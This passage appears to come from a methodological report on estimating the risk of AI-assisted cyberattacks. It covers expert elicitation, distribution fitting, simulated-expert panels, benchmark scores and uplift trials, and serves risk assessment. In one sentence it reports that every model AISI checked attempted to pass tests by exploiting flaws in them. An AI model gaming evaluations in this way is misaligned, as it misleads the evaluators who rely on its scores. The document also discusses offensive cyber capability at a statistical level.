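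The classical model suits fields with good seed questions, such as volcanology, where records are long and new measurements are made regularly. For AI-assisted intrusions, an analyst could ask experts seed questions about unpublished incident statistics or the scores of newly tested AI systems. It's less clear that an expert who does well on those questions is also good at judging what attackers will do with a new system.

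### Overconfidence and the four-part question

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should have been, given how accurate their knowledge was. The size of the error depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the ranges.

Murray and colleagues get their estimates using IDEA's four-part question, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then her confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value is within the range.

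Considering both extremes before settling on a best guess makes it harder for the expert to fix on one number and add a token margin. She also gives her range first and then says how confident she is in it, so she doesn't have to imagine what a preset level such as 90 percent confidence feels like.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the format with epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Across three studies with 21, 24 and 34 participants, ranges that should have contained the true value 80 percent of the time did so 68 percent of the time. The participants were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier research. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-part question produced less overconfidence than asking for a best guess and a range at a set level of confidence.

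Since experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Hemming and colleagues use a simple rule. If an expert's best guess is $B$, her lowest value $L$ and her confidence $C$, the lower end at a standard confidence $S$ is

$$L' = B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C},$$

and the upper end works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess for access is 20 percent, with a range from 15 to 25. If she is 90 percent confident, her 90 percent range is the one she gave. If she is only 60 percent confident, it becomes 12.5 to 27.5 percent.

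Three experts answer the access question in the running example. All their answers are invented:

| | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 15% | 10% | 90% |
| Expert B | 15% | 25% | 20% | 90% |
| Expert C | 25% | 35% | 30% | 90% |

At least two of them must be overconfident, because the true rate can be in at most one of these ranges, unless it falls exactly where two ranges meet.

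### Fitting a distribution to each expert

The analyst now turns each row into a distribution. For a probability, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and can lean either way. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which behave roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the distribution gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. Given a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, the analyst can calculate

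$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1, \qquad a = mk, \qquad b = (1-m)k.$$

For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a 90 percent range extends about 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Each of the three experts gave a margin of 5 points, so each has a standard deviation of about 3 points. For expert B, this makes $k$ about 177, which gives roughly Beta(35, 141). In effect, she claims to know as much as someone who had watched 177 campaigns.

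This shortcut treats the best guess as the mean, which is reasonable when the range is symmetrical. But Murray and colleagues, in their cyber report, fit the curve numerically to the range and the mode, or most likely value, citing evidence that experts tend to give the mode as their best guess. The mean and mode can differ greatly when the range is lopsided. If an expert says that 15 percent is most likely and is 90 percent confident that the value is between 5 and 35 percent, the fitted curve is about Beta(3.4, 14.6), whose mean is 19 percent. An analyst who multiplied best guesses along the attack path would use 15 percent and underestimate the risk.

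Quantities such as the number of campaigns have no natural upper limit of 1. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$, with a mode $m$ and the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

If the number of campaigns is at least 10 a year, at most 60 and most likely 20 (invented figures), the mean is (10 + 4 × 20 + 60)/6 = 25. But an expert's lowest and highest plausible values aren't absolute limits, so Murray and colleagues adjust the limits $a$ and $b$ until the expert's range contains the share of the distribution that matches her confidence. This puts the limits outside her range. A PERT distribution still has a maximum, so it can't represent a small chance of an enormous loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme outcomes separately.

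### Pooling the three estimates

The simplest way to combine the three experts' distributions is an equal-weight mixture. The analyst picks an expert at random, draws a value from that expert's distribution, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues do this in their cyber models. In each draw, they use one expert's answers for the whole attack because one person's answers tend to be related.

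For the access node, the mean of the mixture is the average of the three means, 20 percent. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts: the average variance within the experts' distributions, and the variance between their means. In percentage points,

$$\text{variance} = 3^2 + \frac{(10-20)^2 + (20-20)^2 + (30-20)^2}{3} \approx 75.7,$$

so the standard deviation is 8.7 points. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the experts.

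The mixture has three peaks, at 10, 20 and 30 percent, with dips between them. Nobody has a good reason to think that 15 percent is less plausible than both 10 and 20. The dips appear only because the analyst asked three people, and a fourth might well have said 15. The analyst can therefore reasonably replace the mixture with Beta(4, 16), a smooth curve with the same mean and spread. Its mean is 20 percent, its standard deviation is 8.7 points, and 90 percent of it lies between about 7 and 36 percent. Its parameters add up to only 20, so the pooled judgement represents far less evidence than any one expert claimed to have.

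Averaging the ends of the ranges gives a very different result. The three low ends average 15 percent and the three high ends 25 percent, so the combined range is the same as expert B's. The standard deviation is still only 3 points, and the other two experts' best guesses are outside the range. The result would have been the same if the experts had all agreed on 20 percent, so this method hides their disagreement.

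Another method is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The experts' odds are 0.111, 0.25 and 0.429. The cube root of their product is 0.228, which corresponds to a probability of 18.6 percent. There is some evidence from forecasting for methods of this kind. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged the logarithms of the odds and then moved the result away from 50 percent. This did better than a simple average on geopolitical questions. The adjustment makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't, because their combined knowledge justifies more certainty than any one of them has alone.

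For the access node, the choice between 18.6 and 20 percent hardly matters, but the choice of method would matter more if one expert were extremely sceptical. If expert A had said 0.1 percent instead of 10, the ordinary average would be 16.7 percent and the geometric pool only 4.5 percent. An analyst who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm has good reason not to let one person lower the estimate that much. The geometric pool of the three best guesses is also a single number, so the analyst would still have to work out the spread separately.

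The running example uses Beta(4, 16) for access, which has a mean of 20 percent instead of 15. With the other two nodes unchanged, the chance that a campaign succeeds rises from 4.5 to 6 percent. If the analyst uses only the mean, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent campaigns rises from 60 to 71 percent.

### Equal weights or performance weights

Suppose the analyst weighted the experts by their performance on seed questions, giving expert A 70 percent, expert B 20 percent and expert C 10 percent. The pooled chance of access would be 14 percent instead of 20 percent. The analyst therefore needs to know whether that performance justifies a change of this size.

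The best evidence comes from studies that used Cooke's own method. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 such studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. That test is easy to pass, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33, on a score that combines accuracy with narrow ranges.

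Equal weights, however, were more accurate on the new questions. Performance weights scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower, carrying about twice as much information by Colson and Cooke's measure. A decision-maker who needs a precise answer may accept the lower accuracy. In a risk model, a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst outcomes, so equal weights are the safer default unless there are many seed questions closely related to the real one.

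Performance weights and equal weights sometimes give similar results. A 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels used Cooke's protocol with 22 experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that its published performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to an equal-weight pool of the individual estimates. The experts on access have answered no seed questions, so the running example weights them equally.

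Without seed questions, an analyst can at least check whether experts give wider ranges when their views are unusual. Murray and colleagues did this for their nine-person cyber panel by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of her best guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts showed almost no tendency to give wider ranges when they were outliers. This check tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the outlier may be right.

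### Language models as simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists three sources of estimates: specialists in the field, experienced forecasters and language models simulating experts. The participants considered human specialists the most valid source but a scarce one, and saw forecasters as a partial substitute. They thought language models could supplement or replace human experts, provided analysts use them in a structured process like those designed for people.

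In SaferAI's version, Murray and colleagues first have a language model analyse a benchmark task and describe what else an AI system could probably do if that task were the hardest it could reliably solve. They then give the model this analysis, the details of the attack step and the baseline. The model sets a minimum and a maximum, weighs the arguments, compares its estimate with the baseline and produces a final probability with a range and a degree of confidence. The instructions include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past.

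The researchers repeat this with five personas and average the answers. One persona is a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by simulating attacks and cares about what works in practice. For the cyber models, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran only one round of estimates, because a second had made little difference.

Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested the approach in a technical report for SaferAI. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the simulated experts could tell hard benchmark tasks from easy ones by their descriptions. Their risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve and responded sensibly to changes in the attacker's skill and the target's defences. The simulated experts also closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. In a separate check, their uplift estimates from two benchmarks that measure similar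 capabilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These tests can expose an estimator that produces nonsense, but one whose estimates were consistently ten times too low could pass most of them.

Murray and colleagues also compared the simulated experts directly with the nine human experts on the ransomware model, with less reassuring results. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated estimates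 of total risk may be systematically too low.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because five personas of one model are less varied than nine people. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts mostly avoided this mistake, possibly because they saw all the tasks side by side.

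The most thorough test from 2026 is by Lorenz and Fritz, who ran panels of five personas on several models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They first tested the panels on questions with known answers by hiding one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showing the panel the other systems' scores and asking for the missing one. On three benchmarks, the average error for those two models was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When they removed the names of the systems and the benchmark, the panels did little better than chance on one benchmark and worse than chance on the other two. The panels were therefore relying largely on prior information about particular AI systems, which would help less in judging how often criminals get into a firm.

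The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion made the spread even less informative. In a replication of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different models by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. A panel of personas on one model is therefore closer to a single expert than to five. Given these results, Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between different models.

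The simulated panels matched human panels well on questions close to known baselines, but less well on distant or open-ended ones. In SaferAI's earlier pilot study, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. For sea levels in 2050 under high warming, however, both models' medians were about half the human median.

One disagreement was caused by the wording of a question. The ransomware briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the amount paid when a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the simulated experts' written reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimate was then within 6 percent of the human median.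 A human panel would also have left written reasons, but reconvening it would have cost far more. Because rerunning a model is cheap, old estimates are also easy to update. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 ice-sheet observations that had appeared after the original study, its median estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent.

For the access node, an analyst could add a simulated panel to the three human experts but should count it as one expert. Suppose five personas of one model all give an estimate of 12 percent (an invented result). If the analyst counts each persona as an expert, the average of the eight estimates is 15 percent, and a single model has five-eighths of the weight. If she counts the panel as a fourth expert, the average is 18 percent.

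## Turning capability scores into likelihoods

Unlike access, the node for technical completion is based on a measurement, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", on which an AI system has to complete a 32-step attack. It estimates that people would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a new checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

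Before using a score of 60 percent in the model, an analyst has to work out what the test measured and how precisely, and then what the result implies for a real attack.

### What the test measured

The test suits the node fairly well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which is much like stealing the customer records in the running example. The attack also starts once the intruder has access to the network, so the result is conditional on access.

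However, the network was an easy target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that its test networks had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the AI system was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In July 2026, AISI said its test networks still lacked these features.

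Active defenders belong to the containment node, so their absence matters less here than it might seem. But security software can block a technique even when nobody is watching, which makes the attack itself harder, so 60 percent is probably too high for a firm with ordinary protection.

The test may also understate what attackers could do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could run the system for longer or try again after a failure. If each run independently had a 60 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in two runs would be 84 percent. The running example has one run per campaign, but an analyst with evidence that attackers retry should raise that number.

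The result also applies to only one version of the model. An earlier checkpoint finished all 32 steps in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, an overall success rate of 30 percent would correspond to 96.3 percent per step, and 60 percent to 98.4 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a small gain in per-step reliability can similarly double the success rate on a long task.

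### How much ten runs can show

The simplest way to turn the result into a distribution is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible before the test. This is the same as Beta(1, 1). The analyst adds the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second:

$$\text{Beta}(1 + 6,\; 1 + 4) = \text{Beta}(7, 5).$$

The mean is 7/12, or 58 percent, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent. The mean is slightly below 60 percent because the uniform prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

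In the running example, changing the technical completion rate from 60 to 58 percent hardly changes the central result. Assuming a 20 percent chance of gaining access and a 50 percent chance of finishing before containment (both invented), the chance of at least one success in 20 independent campaigns falls from 71 to 70 percent. But a completion rate of 31 percent would make it 47 percent, and a rate of 83 percent would make it 82 percent.

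Many evaluation reports give no error bars at all, and those that do often use a normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 6 successes in 10 runs, the normal approximation gives an interval of 30 to 90 percent. For 10 successes in 10, it gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent, although ten runs are too few to rule out failures. The Beta method gives about 72 to nearly 100 percent for the same result.

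The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated evaluations with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the Beta method and the Wilson method, an adjusted formula that most statistical software includes, contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. For 6 in 10, the Wilson interval is also 31 to 83 percent.

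The main simulation somewhat favoured the Beta method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Beta method generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that a uniform prior is often hard to defend, since an analyst usually knows something about how similar models performed or how hard the tasks are. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform prior because the error bars then depend only on the test. A uniform prior is the better convention for reporting a test result, because a reader can add outside knowledge later but can't easily remove it. A threat model needs that knowledge, and the analyst includes it by using the test result to update expert judgement.

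Analysts can use the same distributions to compare models. The earlier checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 give Beta(4, 8), with an interval from 11 to 61 percent. This overlaps with the later checkpoint's interval, so the comparison is inconclusive under the rule that Luettgau and colleagues suggest. But if the analyst draws a value from each distribution many times, the later checkpoint has the higher rate in about 90 percent of the draws. That is fairly strong evidence of improvement, and the analyst can use the 90 percent directly in a risk model.

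### Ten runs on one network

Beta(7, 5) describes the uncertainty about how often this checkpoint would finish this attack on this network. The uncertainty about other networks is larger because the data are clustered, meaning that runs on the same network share its weaknesses.

Clustering among test questions can affect the precision of a score more than the number of questions does. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school mathematics questions generated from templates by changing the details. A score from 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the questions were ten versions each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

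The standard correction is the design effect. If each cluster contains $m$ observations whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The data are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. For the maths templates, Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project, the figure was only 0.037. Applied to ten runs on one network, these values would make the runs worth 1.3 and 7.5 independent observations.

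Nobody can estimate the right value from the runs, because they contain no comparison between networks. AISI had just one other such range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The same checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. With a correlation of 0.74, even an unlimited number of runs on the same network would provide less information than 1.4 independent observations. Five runs on each of ten networks would usually be far more informative about firms in general than 50 runs on one.

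When there are several clusters, a hierarchical model can jointly estimate the variation within and between them. It gives each cluster its own success rate but assumes the rates come from a common distribution. Estimates for clusters with little data therefore move towards the overall average, while those for clusters with a lot of data stay close to the cluster's own results. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling and recommend it for small evaluations of AI agents, where each run may be expensive.

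One of their examples shows why the structure matters even with plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78 percent, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the two scores. If a step in a threat model depends only on coding, the analyst should use the coding score, since neither overall figure is much use.

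*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models also gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for AI agents when data were scarce. But a hierarchical model fitted to one or two networks would depend heavily on its assumptions. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find that even repeated runs of the same tasks can vary more than a simple success rate implies, especially with agents. An analyst should therefore treat the width of the interval from 31 to 83 percent as a minimum.

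### Choosing which scores to use

A capability score is useful as a key risk indicator only if the test resembles the relevant step in the threat model and stronger AI systems can still score higher on it. Many cybersecurity tests no longer leave room for higher scores.

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and according to *Section 3* of an online digest of its report on Mythos Preview, both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 solved every one on the first attempt. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models.

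AISI's suite of separate cyber tasks has almost the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest tasks every time. This leaves the analyst with the following candidates for technical completion:

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Value as an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 of 35 challenges | Tests isolated skills; can't distinguish stronger models |
| AISI's separate tasks | All six tasks estimated at over 8 hours | Also isolated skills; close to its ceiling |
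| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs | A whole attack on an office network; room for improvement |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs | A whole attack, but on a different kind of target |

The Last Ones is the best of these tests for the running example. Combining it with Cybench would add little because neither includes defenders. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining tests whose weaknesses are independent. For instance, a test with easier tasks on a defended network would complement The Last Ones better than another test without defenders.

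They also recommend that benchmarks include a measure of difficulty. Cybench uses the time the fastest human team took to solve each challenge. AI systems rarely solve a challenge that took people a long time while failing quicker ones, so the hardest challenge a system can solve is a good summary of its ability. With only a percentage, an expert would have to guess which challenges the system had solved.

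### Asking experts what a score implies

Conditional elicitation, in which experts estimate the chance that a step succeeds given a test result, is the most flexible way to turn a score into a likelihood. Murray and colleagues tried this early on in their Cybench pilot, and SaferAI later used it in its nine cyber models.

In the scenario, a criminal group attacked a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The experts considered one step, developing and deploying malware after a successful phishing attack. Professional forecasters in another study had put the baseline for that step at 25 percent.

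The researchers chose five Cybench challenges that were relevant to malware and concerned attack more than defence. The fastest human solution times ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI system could solve. They assumed the group could already use the system, and left the chance of getting past the developer's safeguards for a separate estimate.

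Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through. Seven completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two of those because they had misunderstood the question. The experts worked online in two groups for two hours. For each challenge, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

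Their combined estimates rose with the difficulty of the challenge:

| AI system available to the group | Chance that the malware step succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 25% (given to the experts) |
| Models current at the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% |
| A model that solves the whole benchmark | 40–65% |

A model that saturated Cybench would therefore make the step 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a system able to solve hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system effectively.

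The individual answers also show how discussion affected the estimates. On the fourth challenge, the three remaining members of group A first said 40, 55 and 60 percent. After talking, the expert who had said 40 moved to 55, and the other two ended at 60. That expert may have heard a good argument or followed the majority, and with so few people an analyst can't tell which.

Both groups had the same information about the AI system but disagreed about whether the test was relevant, so more precise scores would not have resolved this. Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag challenges would not help, and that researchers need tests closer to the actual step.

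The pilot's numbers are weak evidence for other reasons too. The experts saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. They also wondered whether "can solve" meant solving a challenge once or consistently, and whether some challenges took people a long time only because they were tedious. The meaning of "can solve" matters for the running example, since 6 successes in 10 is well short of consistent.

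Because models have now saturated Cybench, the curve from the pilot gives the same 40 to 65 percent for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and any stronger system. An analyst would need to repeat the exercise with a harder test to get a current estimate. For the running example, she could ask experts how often attackers would complete the technical work at a real firm, given a system that finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. She should describe the missing defences in the question, because otherwise some experts will allow for them and others won't.

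### From task length to a chance of success

Another route relies on the observation that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The 50 percent time horizon, $h_{50}$, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the system succeeds half the time. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

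$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{b}},$$

where $b$ determines how quickly success declines. A second point on the curve, such as the 80 percent horizon $h_{80}$, is enough to calculate it:

$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (h_{50}/h_{80})}.$$

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50 percent horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and the 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50 percent horizon is exactly 16 hours, $b$ is about 0.84, and the chance of success on an 8-hour software task is about 64 percent.

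METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the real 50 percent horizon were 32 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the chance of success on an 8-hour task would be 69 percent. This estimate is fairly stable because 8 hours lies between the 80 percent and 50 percent horizons. At 20 hours, the estimated human time for The Last Ones, the curve gives 45 percent with the 16-hour horizon and 57 percent with the 32-hour one. Both are compatible with 6 successes in 10 attempts, but so is almost any figure from 31 to 83 percent, so the result is a weak test of the curve.

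The curve transfers poorly between types of work. It gives a 64 percent chance of success on an 8-hour software task, but Mythos Preview solved every cyber task longer than 8 hours in AISI's suite, with a fairly small budget of 2.5 million tokens. The suite had only six such tasks, and AISI has few measurements of how long they take people. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

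Task length is still useful for steps that have no benchmark. An investigator may be able to say that a step takes a skilled person about a day, even if she doesn't know how well an AI system would do it. The analyst can then read a rough probability off the curve and give it a wide interval.

She also has to allow for AI progress during the period the threat model covers, because when that period is twelve months, the date of a score can matter as much as its error bars. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80 percent horizon for software has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If both horizons kept growing at that rate for a year, the chance of success on the 8-hour task would rise from 64 to about 90 percent.

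### From lower costs to more attacks

AI can also increase risk by reducing the resources an attack requires, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measure this effect in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. According to Murray and colleagues' description of the method, Rodriguez's team used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, which they divided into stages. Experts identified the bottlenecks, defined as steps that each take at least 10 percent of the attacker's resources. The team then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

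If a step accounts for a share $s$ of an attack's total cost and AI cuts the cost of that step by a fraction $r$, the total cost falls by the fraction $s \times r$. As an invented example, suppose that an attack costs $100,000, a bottleneck step accounts for 40 percent of this, and AI cuts the cost of that step by three-quarters. The attack then costs $70,000. If AI made the step free, the attack would still cost $60,000.

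The same arithmetic supports the 10 percent rule, because removing a step that takes less than a tenth of the budget saves less than a tenth of the total. But the rule would miss an AI system that had a large effect by making many small steps cheaper. Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in attackers' costs is also demanding, because AI would have to affect steps that make up at least 90 percent of the total.

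To turn a saving into a likelihood, the analyst needs to know what attackers do with the money. If they spend the same total as before, a 30 percent saving pays for 43 percent more attacks. In the running example, 20 campaigns would become about 29, and the annual chance of at least one success would rise from 70 to 82 percent. If the number of suitable victims or skilled people limits the attackers, the saving might only increase their profit.

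Cost data are therefore more useful for estimating the number of attempts than the chance that one succeeds. Murray and colleagues put more weight on likelihoods, partly because they expect these to apply to more kinds of risk. That emphasis seems right for a determined, well-funded attacker, but cost may explain more of the behaviour of criminals who choose between many possible targets.

### Measuring uplift with people

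An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the inputs to a threat model. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The trial measures the baseline and the uplift under the same conditions. Its results also reflect people's mistakes in using AI, which a test of the system alone leaves out.

But trials need many participants, especially when success is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices doing laboratory work. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. That is four people against five, which is very weak evidence that AI made no difference. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the standard sample-size formula, to have an 80 percent chance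 of detecting even a doubling from 6.6 percent.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An analyst should use the whole interval. If the same ratio applied to three successive steps, success on all three would be 2.7 times as likely at the central estimate, but between 0.4 and 18 times as likely across the interval.

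The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't measure the uplift from current ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. In its research, both novices and more technical people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges using AI agents, which can carry out the work themselves instead of only giving advice.

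Even a large and recent trial would measure performance on a task rather than the likelihood of harm. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti that tries to connect the two. It starts from a hypothetical trial result, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science undergraduates who can do a dangerous laboratory task, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. That estimate still depends on judgement about how many people would attempt an attack and what else could stop them.

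### Which way the errors run

Saturation makes scores understate ability, because a system that solves every task may be far better than the test requires. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several new benchmarks designed to keep up, including one that the testing company Irregular released in June. Weak prompting, poor tools and tight token budgets also make scores too low. AISI uses a simple set-up for its separate tasks so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do.

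Contamination can instead inflate scores. If the tasks or their solutions were in the training data, a system may remember an answer it could not have worked out. Cybench is particularly at risk because its challenges come from public competitions. A system can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for such behaviour had attempted it, so evaluators should read the records of successful runs before counting them.

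Testing without defenders can greatly raise an attacker's success rate. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of attempts on undefended networks and 0 to 55 percent on networks with AI defenders. In the running example, most of the drop in success belongs in the containment node, because the study's defenders were there to stop the attackers.

When the test tasks differ from the real step, the test results may overstate or understate the chance of success. A puzzle with one hidden weakness may be harder than an attack on a firm that has neglected basic security, and much easier than an attack on a well-run bank. The analyst can't assume that these errors cancel out. In the running example, she can keep Beta(7, 5) as the distribution for success in the test and separately estimate a transfer factor for how much higher or lower the rate would be at the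 firm.

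## Turning defensive response times into likelihoods

The last node in the running example is the chance that the attackers finish before the defenders contain them. So far it has had an invented value of 50 percent. An analyst can estimate it better by comparing defensive response times with the time an attack takes.

### Detection, reaction and protection

Incident reports mostly use four measures of defensive speed. Time to detect runs from the start of an intrusion until the defenders notice it. Dwell time is the same interval, reconstructed afterwards by investigators. Time to contain usually runs from detection until the defenders have shut the intruder out. Time to patch is how long a firm takes to fix a known flaw in its software.

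The containment node should cover the whole time from access to containment, which is detection time plus reaction time. Patching mostly affects whether attackers get in, so it belongs in the access node. Experts who estimate access should already be allowing for unpatched software, so an analyst who added patching times separately would count the effect of patching twice.

The idea of judging security by comparing times comes from the security author Winn Schwartau. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners, and his book *Time Based Security* followed in 1999. He gave the basic rule in Times Higher Education in 2000: a network is secure if the time its protection provides is longer than the time needed to detect an attack and react to it,

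$$P > D + R.$$

One of Schwartau's examples is a jewellery shop where detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, nearly all of which is the police response. If the window offers no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds to work. A window that held for three minutes would satisfy the rule.

The rule treats each time as a fixed number, but attackers and defenders are faster on some days than others. A firm that satisfies the rule with its typical times will therefore still sometimes lose.

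### The probability that the attackers finish first

Let $T_A$ be the time from access until the attackers finish, and $T_D$ the time from access until the defenders contain them. The simplest assumption is that both times are exponential, meaning that each side has a constant chance per hour of finishing, $\lambda_A$ for the attackers and $\lambda_D$ for the defenders. To find the chance that the attackers win, multiply the probability density of their finishing at time $t$ by the chance that the defenders haven't contained them by then, and add up over all times:

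$$P(T_A < T_D) = \int_0^\infty \lambda_A e^{-\lambda_A t}\, e^{-\lambda_D t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_D}.$$

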